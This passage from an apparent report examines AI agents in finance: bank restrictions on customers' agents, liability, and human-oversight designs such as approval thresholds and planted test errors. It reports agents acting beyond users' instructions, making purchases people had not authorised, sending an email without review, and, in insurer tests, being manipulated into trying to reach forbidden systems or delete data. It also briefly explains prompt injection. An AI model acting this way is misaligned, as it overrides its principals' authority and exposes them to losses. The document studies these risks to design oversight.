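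Faults may be harder to diagnose when an AI agent is trading. Knight's programmers could in principle read the code to find out why SMARS behaved as it did, although not in time. An AI agent's reasons for a trade may be unclear even afterwards, and reverting to an earlier version of the agent may be no safer than reverting to the old software was for Knight. It is therefore more important to be able to stop the agent without understanding the fault.

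Limits inside each firm may also miss the danger of many agents acting together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for a research bulletin of the European Central Bank. Their AI investors all held shares in the same fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. If too many investors withdraw, a fund can fail even though its investments are sound, much like a bank whose depositors all want their money at once.

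Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps an estimate of how well each one pays. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to make withdrawing pointless. The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how it works. Leaving the fund always pays 1. Staying pays 1.5 nine times in ten and nothing when the fund defaults, so it is worth 1.35 on average. After each result, the program moves its estimate halfway towards what it has just received:

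new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Suppose the program correctly estimates the value of staying at 1.35, and then the fund defaults. The estimate falls to 0.675, which is less than the 1 it can get by leaving, so the program now leaves every time. Unless it sometimes experiments by staying, it never gets the good results that would correct its estimate.

Other investors in the simulation used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These investors never withdrew when the fund was strong. But when its condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions produced different forecasts of what the others would do, and their decisions became hard to predict. Giving each model its own slightly imprecise information about the fund made their decisions more similar. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

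At Knight and Citigroup, an order or a position was far too large for the firm that placed it. In this simulation, every investor could make a withdrawal of ordinary size, so a hard block at any one firm would not be triggered. Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may need circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone when prices fall too far or too fast. Breeden raises the possibility of similar market-wide stops for faulty AI models.

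The simulation covers one simplified decision, whereas real funds have managers, rules on withdrawals and investors of many kinds. Its most alarming result comes from a simple learning method rather than from the language models that people now use as agents. To get better evidence, the Bank for International Settlements is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market, partly to find out what makes the agents act alike.

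In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that autonomous AI could worsen market swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, has also raised the possibility that trading agents could collude.

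A market-wide stop would also need a safe state, which is harder to define than it was for Knight's router. Halting trades or withdrawals protects a sound fund from a needless rush, but keeps people from getting money they need that day. Human or AI investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it comes.

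## AI agents inside customers' bank accounts

Knight and Citigroup ran the software that lost them money, and their staff had the power to stop it. A bank has less control over an AI agent that its customer gets from another company. In October 2026 several large US financial firms announced that they were keeping such agents out of customers' accounts, and the firms themselves confirmed most of the restrictions. After the announcements, unnamed sources told reporters that some agents had gone beyond their users' instructions, but nobody has shown that a customer lost money.

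### What banks confirmed and what they did not

The immediate trigger seems to have been Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Bankers worried that customers would give it their passwords and ask it to manage their cash. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Other firms described their own restrictions that week.

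| Firm | Policy on outside agents | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in as the customer | Chief executive and a spokeswoman |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Company statement |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Chief executive |
| Bank of America | Limits their access while it works out who is liable | Chief executive, in a television interview |
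| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk | The bank's terms, in effect since 24 November |

On 22 October, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for the news site Axios that AI agents the banks had never vetted were getting into customers' accounts. According to the Indian newspaper Mint's account of the report, people familiar with the matter told Axios that some agents appeared to act independently of their users and that some had contacted bank call centres. Two sources separately confirmed to Reuters that major banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions came from Axios, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

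Some agents plausibly misbehaved. American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue. Here's what banks can do about it* describes a Meta executive who discovered that her agent, OpenClaw, was deleting her email inbox. But this one case doesn't show how often agents misuse bank accounts, and Axios didn't report how many accounts were affected.

The word "unauthorised" caused some confusion because, in many of the cases Axios described, customers had authorised the agent by giving it their password, though the bank had not authorised it. A banking source made the same point to Reuters, according to Gulf News, which also found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

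The number of attempts by AI agents to access customers' accounts may be small. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* reports that Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 a week. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said this was "not many" because people weren't using agents that way. His count can include only the agents that Schwab recognised.

In November, Citigroup, PNC and Citizens changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Ally Bank warned customers by email that an agent could misunderstand instructions and lose them a lot of money. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November, and PYMNTS covered them that day in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

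### Why a bank cannot tell an agent from its customer

An agent with a customer's password logs in to the bank's website and clicks through it much as the customer would. If the bank texts a security code, the customer can pass it on. The agent then has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and there is no separate record of what it did.

Banks do look for other clues, such as the device a login comes from. But a contributor to the payments magazine Digital Transactions (2026) writes that the banks he works with cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent. The banks trained their fraud software on human behaviour, so it may miss agents it should stop and block legitimate customers. The source who spoke to Reuters was more confident and said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords. That may well be true of the obvious cases,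 but banks cannot know how many others they miss.

Stricter blocking would also lock out customers. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, of which 1,000 come from agents. Its software detects 90% of the agent logins and misclassifies 1% of the human ones. The bank would block 900 agent logins and 9,990 human logins, so about 92% of blocked logins would be human.

Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let a company know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would help with honest agents, but a criminal's software could leave out the signal. The signal also would not show what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a $120 electricity bill and it sends $1,200. The bank sees a valid login and a payment to a company she has paid before. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports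 that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the customer authorised.

### Permission to look and permission to pay

Most banks will let an agent read an account. The customer approves the connection with the bank, which then gives the outside service a digital key that works only for information such as balances and past transactions. The service doesn't need the password, and the bank can cancel the key without locking out the customer. If the agent tries to make a payment, even because it misunderstood its instructions, the bank rejects it.

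JPMorgan and Citigroup allow this kind of access through approved intermediaries. Schwab is building read-only connections with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. The protocol itself does not prevent payments, so Schwab has to set that restriction. Google and Anthropic have also introduced read-only tools for personal finances.

An agent with read-only access can't send money to the wrong place, but it can still leak private information or give bad advice that the customer acts on.

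An agent can also have limited permission to pay. The broker Robinhood offers separate accounts for agents, with limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer bears the risk, but if she puts $500 into a separate account that doesn't allow borrowing, she can lose only that amount, whereas an agent with her main password can reach everything she can move online.

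### Who pays for a transfer nobody intended

From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. The bank blocks agents but can't catch them all, and the terms cover those that get through. Wells Fargo's terms also treat every transaction by an agent as authorised, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor what agents do.

Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warning does not automatically override federal consumer protection law. That law limits what customers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to whoever made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

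Congress passed this law in 1978, when the person with the password would have been a relative or an employee. It's not obvious how the law applies to the electricity customer, who gave her agent the password but not permission to send $1,200. Prompt injection, in which a criminal hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them, is a harder case because the customer authorised the agent but the criminal chose the payment. Regulators have privately told banks that the law may need clarifying, according to National Law Review. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect lawsuits.

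A customer's ability to withdraw an agent's permission could matter a great deal. National Law Review's article advises banks to record the agent's name when a customer reports it, and to be able to change her login details and reset her registered devices. Without such a procedure, a customer who notices her agent misbehaving may still struggle to stop it.

Bank of America is working with agent developers on rules for liability. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The bank also wants to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money an agent has moved (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

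### What banks and customers stand to gain

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move money out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so borrowers might pay some of that cost.

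For a customer with $10,000 in a checking account, moving it to an account that pays 3.3% would raise the yearly interest from $10 to $330. If the only risk were that the agent would lose the whole $10,000, the extra $320 would outweigh it on average as long as the chance of that loss was below 3.2% a year. Most people would want a much lower chance, since losing all their savings would hurt far more than $320 would help. The customer could also get most of the gain by moving the money once herself, so the agent is most useful to people who would never get round to it.

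JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab has released an assistant named Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. A bank that blocks other companies' agents while building its own has a conflict of interest. Its security worries may still be valid, because an agent with a customer's full password would be just as dangerous if it never moved a deposit to a competitor. The banks' motives will be clearer when we see whether they offer outside agents a safe, limited way to make payments, including to accounts at other institutions.

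Banks and app companies had much the same argument in 2019. A start-up called Cushion logged in to customers' accounts and used a chatbot to dispute bank fees, winning almost $1 million in refunds in just over a year. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reports that, according to Cushion's founder, a large bank had threatened to block the company. Banks said apps might store passwords carelessly and be unable to compensate victims of a hack. App companies replied that customers had a right to use their own data. The banks proposed a controlled connection instead of passwords, and they now offer AI agents the same thing. Cushion's founder feared that such a connection would stop his company from disputing customers' fees.

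The customer's right to choose an outside service is still unsettled. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with services a customer had authorised. A court halted the rule after banking groups sued, and the CFPB is rewriting it. The agency has not yet decided whether banks may charge for access or who counts as a customer's representative.

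FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) argues for giving people this choice because personal financial agents could help households manage their daily finances and build long-term security. Those benefits depend partly on letting the agent act, because someone who forgets to pay bills may also ignore an agent's reminders.

### Watching an agent on a deceptive website

A customer might let an agent act but watch what it does. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well this works on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They built 16 websites, none of them for a bank, and gave each a different trick, such as an extra item in the shopping basket or a box already ticked.

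Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing another eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its detailed results are a little weaker. Supervisors did better in ten tasks and worse in two, and in the other four everybody avoided the trick either way. The average success rate rose from 72% to 85%.

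| People who avoided the trick | Working alone | Watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A box that is already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 tricks | 90% | 98% |

In an earlier phase, Operator handled the same websites without a supervisor. It stopped to ask its user about the five tricks named in the table and avoided the other 11 by itself. People working alone fell for those same five most often. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure may therefore be asking someone who is no better at spotting the problem.

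Only about 11 people did each task under each arrangement, so the results for individual tricks are uncertain. The overall improvement came largely from participants stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trick even if they had not noticed it. A bank customer who did this would avoid the trick, but her bill might go unpaid.

Supervising an agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and often missed what the agent did in between. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

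The participants watched short recordings with a researcher present. At home, customers might do something else, and Bainbridge's argument about long periods of monitoring suggests that their attention would soon lapse. However, agents have improved a great deal since 2025. Claude 3.7, one of the weaker agents in the study, detected a duplicate item in its basket but still paid for it. Today's agents may do that less often, but the study doesn't measure how much less.

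### Wanting to be asked

People seem to care most about approving actions they can't take back. In July 2026, Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026). One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the students first.

On a five-point scale, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Their ratings averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had not acted without their approval.

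However, the agent had done what it was told. One student admitted asking it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Under the new terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, a payment made this way would count as the customer's own, so the bank may consider much more to be authorised than the customer does.

High stakes alone did not make the students want to approve an action. They were fairly relaxed about letting the agent choose which version of an assignment to submit, because they could check the file before handing it in. A bank transfer is more like the email, since it reaches someone else and may be hard to reverse. But the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, and no task involved money, so the comparison with banking is only suggestive.

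People who say they will check an agent's work may not do so. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati asked 56 students at a technical university in Milan to judge an AI's answers to questions about videos. After each of seven answers, the students said how they would use the AI for a similar task in future.

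| Choice | Number of times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI but check its work | 230 | 58.7% |
| Reject its help | 114 | 29.1% |
| Leave the task to it entirely | 48 | 12.2% |

The students kept some control in 79% of the cases where they trusted the AI highly. This fits with the UK survey, in which people were much less willing to use services that acted alone. But the students only had to say they would check, and never had to spend time doing it.

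Their answers also changed during a session of about 15 minutes. At the same level of trust, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each video, or more than threefold from the first to the seventh. The true increase could be close to zero, and it might reflect tiredness rather than growing confidence. If customers also become more hands-off over months of using a bank agent, many will end up giving it more freedom than they first intended.

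### When an agent may buy without asking

An agent that asks about every purchase saves its user little work, so it has to decide when to buy without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, October 2026) compared the decisions of 16 AI models with what people would allow. The study used invented purchases of clothes and hotel stays that varied in price, return policy, urgency and how well the product information answered the buyer's concerns. Fifteen people, each playing the buyer, said whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy.

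People often wanted to be asked before a purchase, even when the product was suitable, the information was complete, the price was normal and returns were free. They allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements.

The models bought much more readily, going ahead in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had not authorised an automatic purchase. The instructions encouraged this by stating that the user did not want interruptions unless necessary and that a recommendation alone would leave the job unfinished, though real customers may well give similar instructions. In 60% of the purchases where the product information was missing or contradictory, the model had recorded the problem but bought anyway.

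The researchers then gave each model a short list of rules that reflected one person's choices, such as asking before buying an item that could not be returned. Unauthorised purchases fell to between 11% and 48%, but the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make rose from 15% to 36%.

A spending limit worked far better. When an otherwise ideal item cost 20% more than the user's stated maximum, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Below the maximum, price had little effect on most models' choices unless their instructions told them to be cautious. A customer who expects to spend $100 but sets a limit of $1,000 may therefore get a $900 purchase. She would do better to set the limit at $120 and let the agent ask for permission to spend more. Her bank could also block payments above the limit, in case the agent ignores it.

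It also helped to add a second model that checked only whether the product information answered the buyer's concern. This model stopped every purchase where the information was missing or contradictory, and it prompted the user roughly a quarter as often as a rule of always asking would have. But the product descriptions in the test stated plainly what was missing, which descriptions in real shops rarely do.

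People also disagreed a lot about what an agent should be free to buy, so no single setting would suit everyone. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own decisions correctly predicted about 79% of the time whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. That accuracy is useful for small purchases, but one wrong prediction in five would be far too many for bank transfers. The 15 participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. Two of them had co-written the paper, although excluding them did not change the main results.

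### What the lack of reported losses means

The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that agents had not caused many large ones by late October. Banks were trying to justify unpopular restrictions and had good reason to mention any customer who had lost their savings, but they talked about possible losses instead.

The evidence on small losses is much weaker. A bank that can't tell an agent from its customer can't count agents' mistakes. The new terms make this worse, because a bank that treats every agent's payment as authorised may not record a mistaken one as fraud. The customer who paid $1,200 for electricity might get a credit from the supplier and never tell the bank. The blocked attempts also don't show what the agents would have done if the banks had let them in.

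Even a record with no losses is reassuring only if it is long. Suppose an agent logs in once a week, and its user wants the yearly chance of losing everything to be below 3.2%, the point at which the expected loss cancels out the extra interest. The chance per login must then be below about 0.06%. To show this with 95% confidence, a bank would need to observe about 4,900 logins without such a loss, which would take nearly five years at 20 logins a week, the top of Schwab's range of blocked attempts.

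Those logins also would not prevent a shared fault like Knight's. For example, a hidden instruction on a popular website could mislead thousands of customers' agents on the same day.

Handling money without an agent also carries risks. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, before products like Muse existed. An agent might protect some people from scams and expose others to new ones, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

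Banks could start by giving agents their own logins and publishing how many payments the agents make, how many of those payments customers dispute, and how much money customers lose. Researchers could also test agents on dummy accounts with deceptive bills and fake suppliers. Until such figures exist, customers who want to use an agent can limit the damage by giving it a separate account with little money in it and not sharing the password to their main account.

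## Rules that require a person to approve what an AI agent does

While banks try to keep out their customers' AI agents, the largest banks increasingly use their own in payments and fraud detection, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has written guidance on supervising such agents. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) came out as a draft on 10 June and in final form on 15 October.

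DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) sets out 12 non-binding practices, which it describes as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. A national supervisor may well ask a bank why it ignores them.

### From the June draft to the October text

The FSB asked in its draft for "meaningful" oversight, which requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* reports the same requirement in the final text. The Apple Card staff who could not change a credit limit lacked the authority, and AccComp's accountants had little incentive because their software was almost always right.

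Approval is only one of the forms of oversight in the draft.

| Form | What people do | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot alerts staff to a frustrated customer |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that helps with monitoring | Automated alerts |
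| Human in command | Decide how much freedom the AI has and set its limits | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | A refused loan |

For agents that handle customers' money, the draft suggested having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggested not giving agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, and keeping records of what the agents do.

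The final text is firmer about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. A trigger can depend on more than the payment amount. For example, an agent might be free to pay a regular supplier £300 but have to ask first if the supplier's account number changed yesterday.

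The FSB also dropped its advice that firms adapt human resources processes to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It now advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to CNA.

The comparison with employees had some merit. Like a new clerk, an agent needs its own identity in the firm's systems and access only to what its work requires, and the draft separately recommended both. But a manager who has seen a clerk handle 500 invoices correctly can expect much the same of the next 500. An agent may behave differently once it has new tools or prompts, according to a passage from the final text in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm may also run 1,000 copies of the same agent, which could all make the same mistake on the same day.

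An agent might also bypass the process meant to control it. DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent decides when a payment needs approval, a manipulated agent could fail to ask for it. The bank's payment software should therefore enforce the rule for when approval is needed, and the agent should not be able to change that rule.

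### What European law requires

Two European laws go further than the FSB by creating enforceable duties. Both mainly cover decisions that affect individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan, and neither generally requires a person to approve an agent's payment to a supplier.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. When a lender relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

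Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a lender would not avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal. The authorities expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance.

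After this ruling, a score can still fall under Article 22 even when a loan officer makes the final decision, depending on how much influence the score has in practice. The court gave no percentage, so a lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of 20 can't be sure whether Article 22 applies. The test is how heavily lenders rely on a score, not whether the score is accurate enough to justify that reliance, so Article 22 could apply even to a lender that relies appropriately on a very good score.

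Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act lists two uses in finance as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, with an exception for software that detects fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for people's life and health insurance. Trading programs, robo-advisers and agents that pay bills are not on the list. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

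Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system that a person can oversee effectively, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Effective oversight is a better aim than approval of each decision, but it is harder to check. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still lack the time or information to find a mistake.

### When rejecting takes more work than approving

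The design of an approval task can make people more likely to accept errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people evaluated an AI's suggestions for labelling data. The researchers varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they were paid for performance. People who had to make corrections engaged less and were more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

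This makes sense if rejecting a suggestion creates work and accepting it does not. An approval screen for payments can easily have the same flaw. Suppose a reviewer has 12 seconds for each payment. She can approve it with one click, but to reject it she must find the correct account number and fill in a form, which takes six minutes. Each rejection puts her 30 payments behind, so she has a strong reason to approve a payment that looks only slightly suspicious.

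A firm could let the person approving a payment reject it with one click and have a colleague correct it. The experiment suggests this would help, though it involved labelling data rather than payments, and no customer stood to lose money. Human review has also fallen short in finance. Bankers' review of an AI's loan advice at the German savings bank brought no measurable improvement, and the Citigroup trader overrode 711 warnings without scrolling through them.

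Participants who were sceptical of AI were more reliable at detecting errors and more accurate overall than those who favoured automation. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have done better because they were more careful. Still, a bank that asks its most enthusiastic AI users to supervise its agents may be choosing the wrong people.

### One reviewer and 2,000 payments a day

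Suppose a company's agent prepares 2,000 payments a day, and one reviewer has 400 minutes to approve them. If she must approve them all, she has 12 seconds for each. If only the largest 5% need approval, she has four minutes for each of those 100 payments, but nobody looks at the other 1,900.

We can compare these rules using an example with invented figures. One payment in 200 is wrong, whatever its size, and the company loses the full amount of any wrong payment that goes out. The 100 largest payments average £5,000 and the others £200. The reviewer catches 10% of errors when spending 12 seconds on each payment and 80% when spending four minutes.

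| | No approval | All 2,000 payments | Largest 100 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each payment reviewed | none | 12 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Wrong payments prepared each day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong payments stopped each day | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected daily loss | £4,400 | £3,960 | £2,400 |

Requiring approval for every payment stops more errors than requiring it only for the largest ones, but it saves less money, £440 a day compared with £2,000. It would be the better rule only if the reviewer could catch more than 45% of errors in 12 seconds.

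The threshold has weaknesses too. On average, 9.5 of the ten daily errors are in payments that nobody reviews. A criminal who knows the threshold can send invoices just below it. The agent might also split a £5,000 invoice into ten payments of £500 to meet its goal of paying suppliers without delay. The FSB warns about this kind of unexpected interpretation of a goal. The company can prevent such splitting by applying the threshold to the total each supplier receives in a week.

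The workload will also vary, because in practice the company has to set the threshold as an amount of money. If 300 payments exceed it at the end of the month, the reviewer has 80 seconds for each. The company would then need a second reviewer or have to let some payments wait until the next day.

### Checking payments below the threshold

The reviewer could spend three minutes on each large payment instead of four, leaving her 100 minutes to check 25 small payments chosen at random. If the shorter checks lower her catch rate on large payments from 80% to 75%, the company loses £125 a day. The random checks catch about one error every ten days, which saves an average of £20 a day.

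The random checks are useful mainly because they reveal when the agent has got worse. If an update raised the error rate on small payments from 0.5% to 5%, the company's daily losses on them would rise from £1,900 to £19,000. With 25 random checks a day, the reviewer would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error within three days. One error is a reason to check more payments, but not to shut the agent down, since she would occasionally find one even at the old error rate. The sampling costs a net £105 a day, or £26,250 over 250 working days, while discovering one such fault two days sooner would save £34,200.

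A second AI could direct the reviewer to suspicious payments, which is close to what the FSB calls "AI in the loop". Suppose it flags 60% of the wrong small payments and 1% of the correct ones. It would flag about 25 payments a day, about six of them wrong. The reviewer could check them all in the same 100 minutes. She would stop between four and five errors, far more than with random checks, and save over £900 a day. However, if the second AI has the same weaknesses as the agent, it will miss the same errors. The reviewer should therefore keep some of her time for random checks, which can reveal errors that neither AI noticed.

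The Asian Banker interprets the FSB's draft as a response to the limits of human review when agents work at scale. The draft allows AI to do the monitoring where people cannot keep up, but firms and individuals remain accountable. In the example, a person is still needed, but the second AI makes her 100 minutes much more useful.

### Limits, delays and planted errors

Spending limits protect the company even when nobody is checking payments. The small payments normally total £380,000 a day, so the company could have its bank stop them once they reach £450,000. If the agent started paying every invoice several times, it could spend at most £70,000 more than normal in a day. This limit would not stop the losses from the faulty update, because the company would be sending payments of ordinary size to the wrong places.

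Random checks would prevent more losses if there were a delay before the money leaves. If the agent schedules payments three days early and the bank lets the company cancel them until they go out, the reviewer will probably find an error before the first day's wrong payments have left. Without the delay, the same discovery would prevent only later losses. Delays suit regular bills, if the invoices arrive early enough, but not urgent payments. Approval beforehand matters more for payments that can't wait or be recalled.

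All these calculations depend on how many errors the reviewer catches, which few firms are likely to know. In the draft, the FSB recommends investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, since they may be rubber-stamping them. But when errors are rare, a high approval rate is weak evidence of this. With 100 large payments a day and an error rate of 0.5%, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject on about 61% of days.

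The company can measure what share of errors its reviewer catches by planting some. Each day it could add five fake payments with realistic mistakes, such as an account number that doesn't match the invoice, and have its software block them from going out. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would almost never miss all five. If she caught 80 of the 100 fake payments planted over 20 days, the company could estimate her catch rate at 80%, with a margin of error of about eight points.

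Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Besides measuring performance, planted errors may keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. But they take time (20 minutes a day in this example), and they test only the kinds of mistake the company thought of. Staff should know the tests exist, and the company should first use the results to improve screens and lighten workloads. If it immediately uses them to punish people, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which would block correct payments.

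### What an approval proves

Requiring approval makes someone responsible for a payment, even when it catches few errors. A named person has to look at the payment and can be asked why she allowed it. Approval may work very well when there are only a few large transfers a day, because the reviewer has time to phone a supplier about a new account number, using a phone number she already had, and can learn something that the agent had no information about.

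Approval rules can also place responsibility on the wrong person. If a company gives a reviewer 12 seconds to check each payment, its managers have effectively decided to let most errors through. But the next loss may still look like the reviewer's fault because her name is on the approval.

Design Pty Ltd's *Response to Consultation* argues that the FSB's consultation draft treats approval as a control without addressing how a firm creates, documents and later verifies an approval. It also lists convincing impersonation of authorised people among the main threats. A log with only a name and a time does not prove that the right person approved the payment, or that she saw the account number that the bank eventually paid. A better record would include the exact payment and what her screen showed, and any later change to the amount or the account would cancel the approval.

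Requiring a person to approve every payment can also falsely reassure managers. In the example, this rule leaves the company losing £1,560 a day more than a rule that a person approves 5% of payments, but it sounds safer and customers may prefer it. A board would learn more about how much control it has from the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the amount that the agent could lose before anything stops it.
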